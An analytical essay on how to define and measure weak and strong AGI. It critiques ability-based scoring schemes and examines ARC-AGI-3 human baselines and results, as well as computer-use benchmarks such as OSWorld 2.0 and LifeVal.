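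A more basic problem is that some people would score zero on one of the abilities. A person deaf from birth might get no marks for auditory processing. With full marks for everything else, this person would score 0% by the minimum and about 38% by Fourati's measure. No one would take either score as a measure of the person's general intelligence. Fourati writes that a system which fails completely in long-term memory or perception cannot count as general. That is plausible for memory but wrong for any one sense, at least if we apply the same rule to people. A rule that treats a zero the same way in all ten abilities is therefore too crude, whichever average it uses.

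### Do the weights matter?

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes giving the abilities different weights, based on how strongly each one correlates with general intelligence in people and how much the other abilities depend on it. Reynolds argues that a zero for speed and a zero for memory storage should not lower the total score equally, because a slow system can still learn and reason over time, while a system that retains nothing cannot build on experience. An illustrative version gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 12% each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8% each to vision and hearing, 7% each to memory storage and retrieval, and 6% to speed.

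Reynolds's weights give GPT-5 64%, seven points more than equal weights do, because they favour what it was already good at. Storage gets less weight than before, partly because CHC theory treats storage and retrieval as one ability, and Reynolds divides that ability's 14% between them. A system with perfect marks in everything but storage would rise from 90% to 93%. Reynolds describes the figures as a starting point that other researchers could reasonably change, but changing them wouldn't remove the difficulty, because a system with no storage can still earn everything except storage's share of a weighted average. Making that share large enough to matter would let one ability dominate the total. Reynolds also proposes teaching a system new material and measuring how much it retains after one, three and seven days.

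Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the criticism that their weights are arbitrary. They chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, and say other schemes could be reasonable.

The choice of abilities also affects the weights, though this gets less attention. Three of the ten abilities are knowledge, literacy and mathematics, so what models learn best from text makes up 30% of the total. GPT-5 scored 29 of those 30 marks, but only 28 of the 70 marks (40%) for the other seven abilities. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide the mind differently, into perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. They treat knowledge of the world as part of memory and learning as a separate faculty, and they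 leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware. On an average of these ten faculties, a model that knew everything but couldn't learn would probably score lower than it does under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. Burnell and colleagues avoid choosing weights by proposing no total, but they have published profiles only for hypothetical systems.

### Human tests for machines

CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people. Using it to score machines requires the further assumption that a test measures the same ability in a machine as it does in a person. Almost everyone who can write a good essay can also spot the missing letter in a word, so a psychologist can infer the second skill from the first. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but none for letter tasks, because it processes text in chunks rather than letter by letter.

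A test can also give the same score to two models that differ greatly. Holding a short list of numbers in mind is hard for people, and testing this distinguishes well between them. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, even though GPT-5 could handle much longer documents. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the improvement is counted under reading instead.

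In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) checked whether AI models that score well on one test also tend to score well on others, as people do. In people, a single common factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores. On four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, one factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, it explained 64%. This could mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the two groups contained only eight and four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. A common factor could also appear because later models are better at everything. None of the four tests requires remembering anything from one day to the next, so even a very strong common factor would not show whether models have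 this ability, which was the one GPT-5 lacked most.

Hendrycks and colleagues look to human abilities because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also advise testers to reword questions, in case a model has seen the originals in training, and to treat the sample questions as examples of a task rather than the whole task. These are sensible precautions against inflated scores, but they don't show that a zero or a full mark means the same thing for a machine as for a person. It is safest to read the marks literally. For example, "GPT-5 could not recall yesterday's conversation" describes what the model did without relying on a theory of the mind.

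The marks also lack a robust comparison with human performance, a shortcoming that Burnell and colleagues criticize in this and other earlier efforts. Full marks represent someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything on the list, and Hendrycks and colleagues say a college degree would not be enough to earn them. Nobody knows what an average person would score in total, or for reasoning alone.

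### What counts as part of the system?

GPT-5's zero for memory storage depends on a decision not to count long context windows or search tools as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions", workarounds that use a strength to hide a weakness. This principle is hard to apply evenly. A reasoning model that writes out its intermediate steps is arguably using its strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. Yet GPT-5 answered in "Auto" mode, which lets the model reason at length on some questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues counted the results as reasoning.

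If the rule applies to every system, it could exclude one that behaves exactly like an educated adult. Suppose an engineer built such a system from a language model, a separate memory and a search engine. A tester who disconnected the memory and the search engine before starting would conclude that the system wasn't an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues do allow for a memory module, but their example is one that continually adjusts the model's weights. Their framework is better for finding what a model lacks than for deciding whether any possible design is an AGI.

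Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that when a system looks up the date of a battle, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They would decide test by test which tools to allow.

Reynolds suggests testing a system with all its supports, then with damaged ones, and then with none. Reynolds would conclude that the supports were extending a real ability if the score fell by less than 20 points at each step, and that they were standing in for a missing one if it fell by more than 30 points at the first step or nearly collapsed at the second. The test would usefully show how fragile a system is, but not that a fragile system is incapable, since many competent office workers would do badly without their calendar and email archive.

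### Which rule fits which standard?

A system is a weak AGI if it scores at least as well as the average person on reasoning alone, which is the top row of the table of rules. GPT-5's 70% doesn't show whether it passed, because 70% is a share of the available marks, not a percentile. GPT-5 was a weak AGI if the average person would get 60% on the same tasks, but not if the average person would get 85%.

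Taking the minimum of the ten scores comes closest to strong AGI, because "everything an average person can do" rules out a system that lacks an ability altogether, however good its others are. But the pass mark should be the average person's level, which may be well below full marks. The minimum should also be taken over computer tasks instead of abilities, because a system can often do a task in more than one way. Someone with a poor memory can still do the weekly grocery order from a written list, and very little that people do on computers requires keeping a beat. The test should allow whatever tools the average person or the system would normally have, and check whether any task falls below the pass mark. A zero for memory storage is then a strong reason to expect failures, but the result depends on whether the system actually fails a task.

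The ordinary average fits neither standard. A system that scored 5.7 out of 10 on every ability would have the same 57% average as GPT-5, but it would reason less well and remember much more from the previous week.

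## What is human-level reasoning, and have AI systems reached it?

Whether a system is a weak AGI depends on how its reasoning compares with an average person's. A fair comparison needs problems that are new to both, so that it tests fluid reasoning and not memory. Some of these problems call for deduction, which means working out what must follow from given facts, as in a seating puzzle. Others call for induction from examples, or for planning a series of steps before taking the first one. People also have to adapt when feedback shows they are wrong. In a classic test, a player learns to sort cards by colour, and then the examiner starts marking that as wrong without explaining why. The player has to drop the old rule and discover that the examiner now wants the cards sorted by shape.

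A test of weak AGI should rely as little as possible on abilities that a weak AGI may lack. If a system fails a puzzle because it misreads the picture, as Khoja and Hiscott think GPT-5 often did, we learn little about its reasoning. The test should also require little knowledge, since language models have far more than people do. The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI series, puzzles and games run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first test in the series and later co-founded the foundation.

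### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet separates intelligence from skill. A program that has played millions of games of Go against itself can beat any human champion, but it has had more practice than a person could get in many lifetimes, and it can't play draughts. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills instead of how much skill it has. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) restates his definition of AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems that nobody designed or trained it to solve.

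*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the ARC Prize Foundation's newest test, gives the foundation's current definition of AGI, which requires a system to be able to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Read literally, this has the same fault as "anything a human can do", because it requires a system to be able to learn to play chess as well as Magnus Carlsen. It also covers skills that take years to learn, which requires long-term memory. The definition is therefore much more demanding than weak AGI. But the tests built on it take minutes and need little except fluid reasoning, so they are better suited to measuring weak AGI than AGI as the foundation defines it.

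Each puzzle in the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every enclosed space with yellow. The test taker has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or any knowledge beyond what children usually have by the age of four, such as the difference between inside and outside. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. People need about five minutes for a puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first version.

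People are good at these puzzles, but not as good as the foundation's publicity might suggest. A LessWrong post, *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, cites an independent study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on the original training puzzles and 64% on a harder public set. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The models are probably familiar with this kind of puzzle by now, so those scores aren't strong evidence of human-level induction. ARC Prize gives models each grid as an array of numbers without explaining which number stands for which colour, yet the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 named the correct colours. ARC Prize concluded that the model had seen plenty of such puzzles in training. A laboratory can also have a model generate puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on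 the successful solutions, millions of times over. A model trained this way would do well at ARC puzzles because of extensive practice, as the Go program does at Go.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. In one game, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover both effects and then realise that the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner.

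Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine everything the player has learned so far. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and resemblances to existing games. They also made the 110 private games harder than the 25 public ones and different from them, so that practising on the public games would help less.

The format suits a reasoning-only standard. Nothing changes until the player acts, so slow systems aren't penalized. Models receive each screen as text, while people see a picture, so a model with poor vision isn't at much of a disadvantage. The player must remember what happened earlier in the game, but nothing from before it.

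The score depends on how many moves the player makes, because a player who tries everything at random will eventually finish some levels without understanding them. For each level completed,

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A model that takes as many moves as the human it is compared with earns 100%. One that takes twice as many earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would earn 1%. No model reaches ten times, because ARC Prize stops each one at five times the human number to save money. Only moves in the game count, so the time a model spends thinking between moves doesn't affect its score.

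Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose a model plays a game with six levels, whose weights add up to 21. It matches the human on the first four, needs twice as many moves on the fifth, and never finishes the sixth. It earns 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 points for the first four levels and 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 for the fifth, so its score is 11.25/21, or 54%. The overall result is the average across all games.

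### Which humans?

ARC Prize often points out that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed every level, not that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by members of the public at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of the twelve who tried a game called sp80 did.

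The scoring formula also compares models with a better-than-average human. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that, under the launch rules, this was the second-best of ten first-time players, and the score for each level could not exceed 100%. A model that played exactly like the median person would therefore have scored well below 100%.

ARC Prize relaxed both rules on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The human number of moves is now the median among players who completed the level, and a level can earn up to 115%, so a quick level can make up for a slow one. The total for a game still can't exceed 100%. ARC Prize made the change partly because an unlucky early choice in at least one level could rule out the shortest solution. Scores changed by only about half a percentage point.

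The median of those who finished is still a demanding standard, because it leaves out everyone who gave up. In the easiest game, all ten players reached the end, so the median represents an ordinary player. On the last level of sp80, only two of the twelve players finished. When the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle move counts, so the "median" player there is the second-best of twelve, as under the old rules. Fewer people finish the late levels, which carry the most weight.

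Neither baseline shows what the average person would score. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI calculated an average human score of 48% from the public game logs. The company had an interest in a low figure, since it was explaining its own poor result, but the number is plausible. If 42% of attempts reach the end, some of them inefficiently, and the rest earn partial credit, the average should be near the middle of the scale. Commentators have often assumed a much higher figure. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (July 2026), Alberto wrote that humans "reliably score >90%".

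The testers were fairly ordinary people. ARC Prize recruited them in San Francisco without selecting for skill and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. On the forum Hacker News, François Chollet added that many were unemployed or under-employed, unlike the PhDs whom other AI tests use for comparison. But they weren't a representative sample, and two of ARC Prize's choices probably raised their average. It dropped or revised any game that fewer than two people could finish, and it excluded players who rushed through without trying.

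The pass mark for weak AGI on ARC-AGI-3 is about 48%. Official scores for AI models come from the private games, where the pass mark may be lower because those games are harder for people too.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, far below this mark. The table shows the leading results after that. The first column of scores uses ARC Prize's standard software, which is the same for every model. The second gives the best score with software adapted to the model, which can keep more of the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next.

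| Date (2026) | Model | Standard software | Adapted software |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The early failures came more from poor reasoning than from poor observation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recordings of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two into a plan for copying the pattern. GPT-5.5 kept mistaking games for older ones it knew from training, such as Breakout and Tetris, and spent its moves testing rules that didn't apply.

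A model could also clear a level without understanding the game. In another game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 moves while relying on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The first level was easy enough to clear despite this mistake, but on the second the model based a new strategy on it and never recovered. The card-sorting test measures the ability to drop a rule when feedback shows it is wrong, and this evidence suggests that the models of early 2026 were worse at this than most people.

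Scores began to rise quickly in July. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and OpenAI blamed much of the shortfall on the standard software. OpenAI raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by using its own settings, but this was still ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. Two weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol's release, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% with the standard software. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize hadn't seen a model do before.

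GPT-6 Astra passed the average tester's score of 48% in September. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the widely quoted jump from 7.8% to 99.9% compares results from two kinds of software. The like-for-like score is 62.7%, which is still well above the average tester's and eight times what GPT-5.6 Sol scored two months earlier.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with people level by level. With the adapted software, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. Since that baseline is the median of the people who finished, Astra's lead over all the testers, including those who got stuck, was even larger. Once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally needs about as many moves as a person, or fewer. ARC Prize had expected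 that AI systems would need far more exploration than people even when they learned to complete the games.

The recordings also show how Astra did it. It wrote itself notes in its own compact notation, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. Other notes listed the objects on the screen, the rules for how they interacted and the moves still to make. Astra's notes contain a working model of the game. Opus 4.7 had observed many of the right facts in the spring but hadn't combined them into such a model.

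In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard software, at 81.2%. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that software, and no model has yet done so completely. But the average person wouldn't come close to solving all of them either, so this shortfall doesn't give us reason to doubt that the models meet the weak standard, only that they meet a higher one.

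Only a few models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have achieved this. ARC Prize lists xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10% and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 6%. Some weaker models do well on the older puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scores 82% on ARC-AGI-2 but under 3% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores only two points higher on ARC-AGI-2 but 72% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. So the newer test seems to measure something the older one missed, though some of the gap may come from differences in software or from practice on similar games.

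### What research mathematics adds

AI systems also made major discoveries in mathematics in 2026, including two proofs that almost nobody alive could have produced. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that any network that stays connected when any single link is cut has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem about prime numbers.

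This is overwhelming evidence of deduction but weaker evidence about the other parts of reasoning, because GPT-5.6 Sol did this mathematics in the same month that it scored 7.8% on games that many untrained people finish. In January, Chollet and colleagues had explained such contrasts by arguing that AI reasoning was reliable only in fields where the training data covered the necessary knowledge and a computer could check the answers, whereas human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in that way. Mathematics meets both conditions, while a new game with an undisclosed goal meets neither.

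That account fit the models of early 2026 well. It became harder to defend in September, when the model family that was proving theorems also beat most people at the games. Defenders of the account now have to show that the games had become familiar to the models.

### Did the models just practise?

The format of ARC-AGI-3 was already public while Opus 5 was being trained, unlike with earlier models. Anthropic hasn't explained the model's sudden improvement, but the company could have trained it on similar games without seeing the private ones. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private test of interactive puzzle games called Witness, found some signs of this. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as two models released before it, and its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it output the hidden rules before making any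 moves, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

A person who announces the rules before playing has obviously seen something like the game before, and it is reasonable to conclude the same about a model. Ning's results are consistent with training on this genre of puzzle, but they can't show what data Anthropic used, and they concern a model from July. A similar head start might explain part of the later scores. It is hard to see how it could explain all of them, since the private games differ from the public ones by design and GPT-6 Astra still needed fewer moves than the human baseline on nearly every level. Most of the human testers presumably had some practice too, from playing video games.

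Another kind of preparation, writing software for the test, is easier to detect. Early in 2026, researchers at Duke University wrote software to help models with a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The gain came from the researchers' ingenuity and didn't carry over to the other game. Chollet therefore rejects software made for the test but accepts general settings that any paying customer can use, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. The adapted software in the table consists of such general settings.

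A score alone proves less if the system may have been specially prepared for the test. Tufa Labs' entry won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, far above the average tester's 48%, but few people would call it AGI on that basis alone. The same score is stronger evidence of AGI when it comes from a general-purpose model such as GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2, which people also use for programming, writing and mathematics.

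### How far has weak AGI been met?

ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, and again in September, that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI because the games are closed and deterministic. Every game has a fixed goal, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Few everyday problems are like that. A person deciding whether to accept a job has to weigh uncertain outcomes, guess what the manager meant by "flexible hours", and perhaps work out what they want. No ARC-AGI-3 game involves luck or language, so even a perfect score is no evidence about this sort of reasoning.

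Both the objection and the models' cost are good reasons to doubt that these models are AGI in ARC Prize's own sense. Astra's 99.9% run on the 55 private games ARC Prize used cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game before bonuses. Astra learned from fewer moves than people did but cost far more, and "as efficiently as a human" could reasonably refer to either moves or money.

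Weak AGI has no condition about cost and requires only average reasoning. The best models now meet that requirement comfortably on self-contained problems. They deduce far better than almost anyone, and since September they have also been better than the average tester at discovering rules, finding goals and making plans in games they hadn't seen. This holds with either kind of software. Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows whether the models also meet the requirement on problems with uncertain outcomes and vague goals. It would be surprising if systems this capable reasoned worse than the average person about a job offer, but most of the evidence that they don't is indirect.

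The best reason to change this verdict would be a simple problem that most people solve at the first attempt, that needs no special eyesight or long memory, and that the models of late 2026 keep getting wrong. The unfamiliar rule combinations in Witness come closest, but Witness compared Opus 5 on them with an older model, not with people. ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and is unlikely to supply such a problem, because it will focus on the "invention gap", the organisers' term for tasks that require new ideas. A model could fail it badly and still be a weak AGI, because most people rarely invent anything.

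## What would doing everything an average person does on a computer involve?

A strong AGI has to be able to do everything an average person does on a computer, including applying for benefits, ordering groceries, keeping up with friends and earning a living. It can use different methods from a person, such as writing a short program instead of clicking through ten menus, as long as the result is as good and it breaks nothing along the way.

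The table lists some of the main kinds of task, with a reason why each is awkward to test.

| Kind of task | Example | Usual length | Why it is awkward to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms and paperwork | Applying for housing benefit | Up to an hour | Testers can't send false applications to a real office |
| Shopping | Ordering the week's groceries | Minutes | Prices and stock change daily, and many shops block automated visitors |
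| Spreadsheets and documents | Keeping a household budget | Minutes to hours | Many different finished files would be acceptable |
| Video calls | Agreeing on a repair date with a landlord | Half an hour | Every run needs someone at the other end |
| Games | Playing an online card game with friends | An hour or more | Models know popular games from training |
| Learning new software | Switching to a different photo editor | Days | The software has to be new to the system too |
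| Office work | Handling a team's expenses | Weeks | One run takes weeks, and no two weeks are alike |

Few people do all of this well, which is why a workable standard has to allow for training and forgive a few failures.

### Why testers can only sample

Nobody has a complete list of what people do on computers, and nobody could finish one, because new software keeps adding to it. Even counting the tasks is arbitrary, since email could be one task or forty. Computer-task breadth, the share of these tasks that a system can do, therefore depends on how the tasks are divided and weighted. If the seven rows of the table counted equally, a system that failed only at video calls would have a breadth of about 86%. If the rows were weighted by hours spent, the same system would cover nearly everything a night-shift data clerk does and perhaps half of what a sales manager does.

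Testers therefore have to sample. If they could draw *n* tasks at random from everything people do on a computer, a system that fails a fraction *f* of all such tasks would have a (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of passing every one drawn. With 108 tasks, this chance drops below 5% only when *f* is above 2.7%. So a system with a perfect score could still fail one task in 37, or about one every other day for someone who does 20 things a day on a computer.

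Test samples aren't random, because testers choose tasks that they can recreate on a closed machine, reset after each run and grade by a fixed rule. This leaves out most of what people do with other people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give this selection as one reason why AI's scores have grown faster than its economic effects, and add that developers sometimes train models for the tests. A high score on such a sample probably overstates the range of tasks a system can do. Failures are more informative, because a system that reliably fails even a few ordinary tasks that most people can do doesn't do everything.

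### Tasks of a few minutes

OSWorld is the best-known sample of short tasks. It gives an agent a working Linux computer and an instruction, and a script checks the final state of the machine, for example whether the right file exists with the right contents. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) reports that OSWorld has 369 tasks, 101 of which involve more than one application, and that in 2024 people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. It also reports that by July 2026 leading agents had passed 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) put the best agent at 90.2% in August and Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, at 86.0%.

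The comparison isn't exact, because the human score comes from the original tasks, before the faulty ones were repaired. The repairs would probably have raised the human score too, but they are unlikely to have closed the 14-point gap with Fable 5. So the best systems very likely do better on this sample than the people OSWorld tested. But the typical task takes a person only about two minutes, and a total score doesn't show which tasks a system fails. People failed more than a quarter of the tasks and Fable 5 failed a seventh, but they may have failed different ones. If most people can do the tasks that Fable 5 fails, its higher score doesn't make it a strong AGI even for two-minute jobs.

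A newer test, OpenAI's *LifeVal*, announced in November 2026, comes closer to ordinary life. It covers everyday jobs such as finding childcare, managing money and dealing with government paperwork. It has 169 tasks, on which GPT-5.2 averaged 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra 80.6%, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, which beat Astra's score at about a seventh of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

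LifeVal is the best match for strong AGI of all these tests in subject matter, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI published neither the full task list nor the grading method, so an outsider can't tell what an average person would score. OpenAI had also used the test for a year to decide what to improve in its models.

### Tasks of an hour or two

By mid-2026, OSWorld had become too easy to distinguish the best agents. In June, a group led by XLANG Lab released a much harder successor with 108 tasks, described in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls (single requests to act, such as a click or a command) per task, compared with about 30 on the first OSWorld.

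One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to read a guide to the company's account codes, use an old-fashioned claims website, and match emailed receipts to bank transactions. Some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier claim. While the agent is working, an email arrives that changes what it should submit. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the employee can clear up, so the agent has to ask. A second AI model plays the employee and answers from a fixed set of facts.

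Each task has about 27 checkpoints, such as a correct amount in a particular field. Epoch AI, a research group, records the test's two scores separately. Full completion is the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and partial credit is the average share of checkpoints passed. In June the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, had 20.6% full completion and 54.8% partial credit. Since each completed task earns full credit, the other tasks must have averaged about 43%. Opus 4.8 typically did a good part of a job correctly, but the result was unusable.

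The models completed a smaller share of longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take a person between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed a task that takes longer than that.

### How the agents failed

The agents could click, type and write code well enough. Most of their failures came from losing track of the job as a whole. In one task, for example, the agent has to add approved purchases to a company spreadsheet. While it is reading one request, a colleague posts a chat message that overrides an earlier rule. A later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers again. A careful clerk would recheck the orders already entered, but the agents tended to treat the chat as irrelevant and keep following the old rules.

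GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both failed this task. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly instead of opening it in the spreadsheet program, which is fast, but it overwrote a protected row when it should have added new ones. Opus 4.7 used the program on screen and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed a colleague's approval of one item. An average office worker might well miss the approval too, but few would overwrite the protected row, because the program would normally stop them.

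*OSWORLD 2.0* describes four other kinds of failure. Some agents were too slow for a changing screen. On a hotel-booking page, they clicked where the close button of a moving pop-up had been a moment earlier. Others lacked specialised knowledge and used a design program to build a metal bracket that looked plausible but had the wrong dimensions. Many didn't check their work, so they submitted expense claims with wrong fields or missing documents. Finally, agents forgot details they had read early in a long task by the time they needed them.

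These results don't directly show how far AI systems are from the average person. The annotators who wrote most of the tasks first learned the software from tutorials and manuals, and more than 40% of the tasks come from research, education and creative production. Someone who has never opened a design program would also get the bracket wrong. The human figures are times for a skilled user, so they don't show how many checkpoints an average person would miss in an hour and a half of fiddly work.

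The short tasks are more informative. Of those that take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11% were also easy for the agents, meaning the models averaged over 70% partial credit. Another 44% were hard, with an average below 30%. Few of the 108 tasks are this short, so the percentages are rough, but nearly everyone can close a moving pop-up.

### What GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% measures

OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, this is a partial score on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. That means Astra passed an average of 72.6% of the checkpoints, not that it completed 72.6% of the tasks. Even AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a careful review published the same month, lists the figure without mentioning partial credit.

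The launch table doesn't include a full-completion rate for Astra, but other developers and testers have published both numbers. The figures below were current in late November and come from Steel.dev, which tracks results on the test.

| System | Partial credit | Fully completed | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
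| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab |

The four systems whose partial scores are within six points of Astra's completed between 28% and 42% of the tasks, so Astra probably completed about a third. The table's order is a poor guide to which system is better, because with 108 tasks a completion rate of 32% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and the runs used different versions of the tasks, different graders and different software. Fable 5.1 has the highest completion rate, 41.7%, but Anthropic changed the tasks and grading, which makes it hard to compare with the rest. Steel.dev listed no score for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra,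 the strongest public models at the time.

Even so, the best completion rate rose quickly, from 20.6% in June to at least 32% by November. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation, compared with 1.6 hours for the skilled person.

### Tests built on professional work

People arguing about AGI also cite several other tests because they use realistic, valuable work. Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, draws on more than 300 experts in different fields. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* ranks Claude Fable 5 third, with a pass rate of 22.0%. Yet OpenAI lists the same model at 48.7% and GPT-6 Astra at 59.3%. Partial credit probably explains most of the difference again, since IBTimes UK says OpenAI's comparisons on this test use a partial-credit measure. On that measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scores another five points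 higher than its predecessor.

AutomationBench tests AI models on business workflows. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports more recent scores of 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

The Remote Labor Index is the most demanding of these tests. It consists of 240 projects that professional freelancers completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, 3D modelling and video animation. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Human judges compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and that Fable 5 met it on 16.1% in July 2026.

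An average person would score close to zero on the Remote Labor Index, even after a month of training, because few people can produce building plans that a client would pay for. So an 84% failure rate is no evidence that Fable 5 falls short of strong AGI, although it is evidence against Fable 5 meeting definitions of AGI based on most paid work. It is less clear whether a low score on AutomationBench would count against strong AGI, since many people could probably learn routine business workflows in a month. A very high score on any of these tests would show professional skill in the tasks the test covers, but not that a system could attend a parents' evening by video call.

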